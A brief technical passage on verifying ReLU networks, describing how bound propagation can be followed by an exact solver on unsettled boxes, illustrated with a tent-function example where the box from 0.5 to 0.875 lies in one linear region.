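A verifier for ReLU networks could use bounds first, then run an exact solver on the boxes the bounds can't settle. In the tent example with c = 0.25, the bounds can't settle the box from 0.5 to 0.875. That box lies inside a single linear region, so an exact check like Mosaic's filter could settle it.
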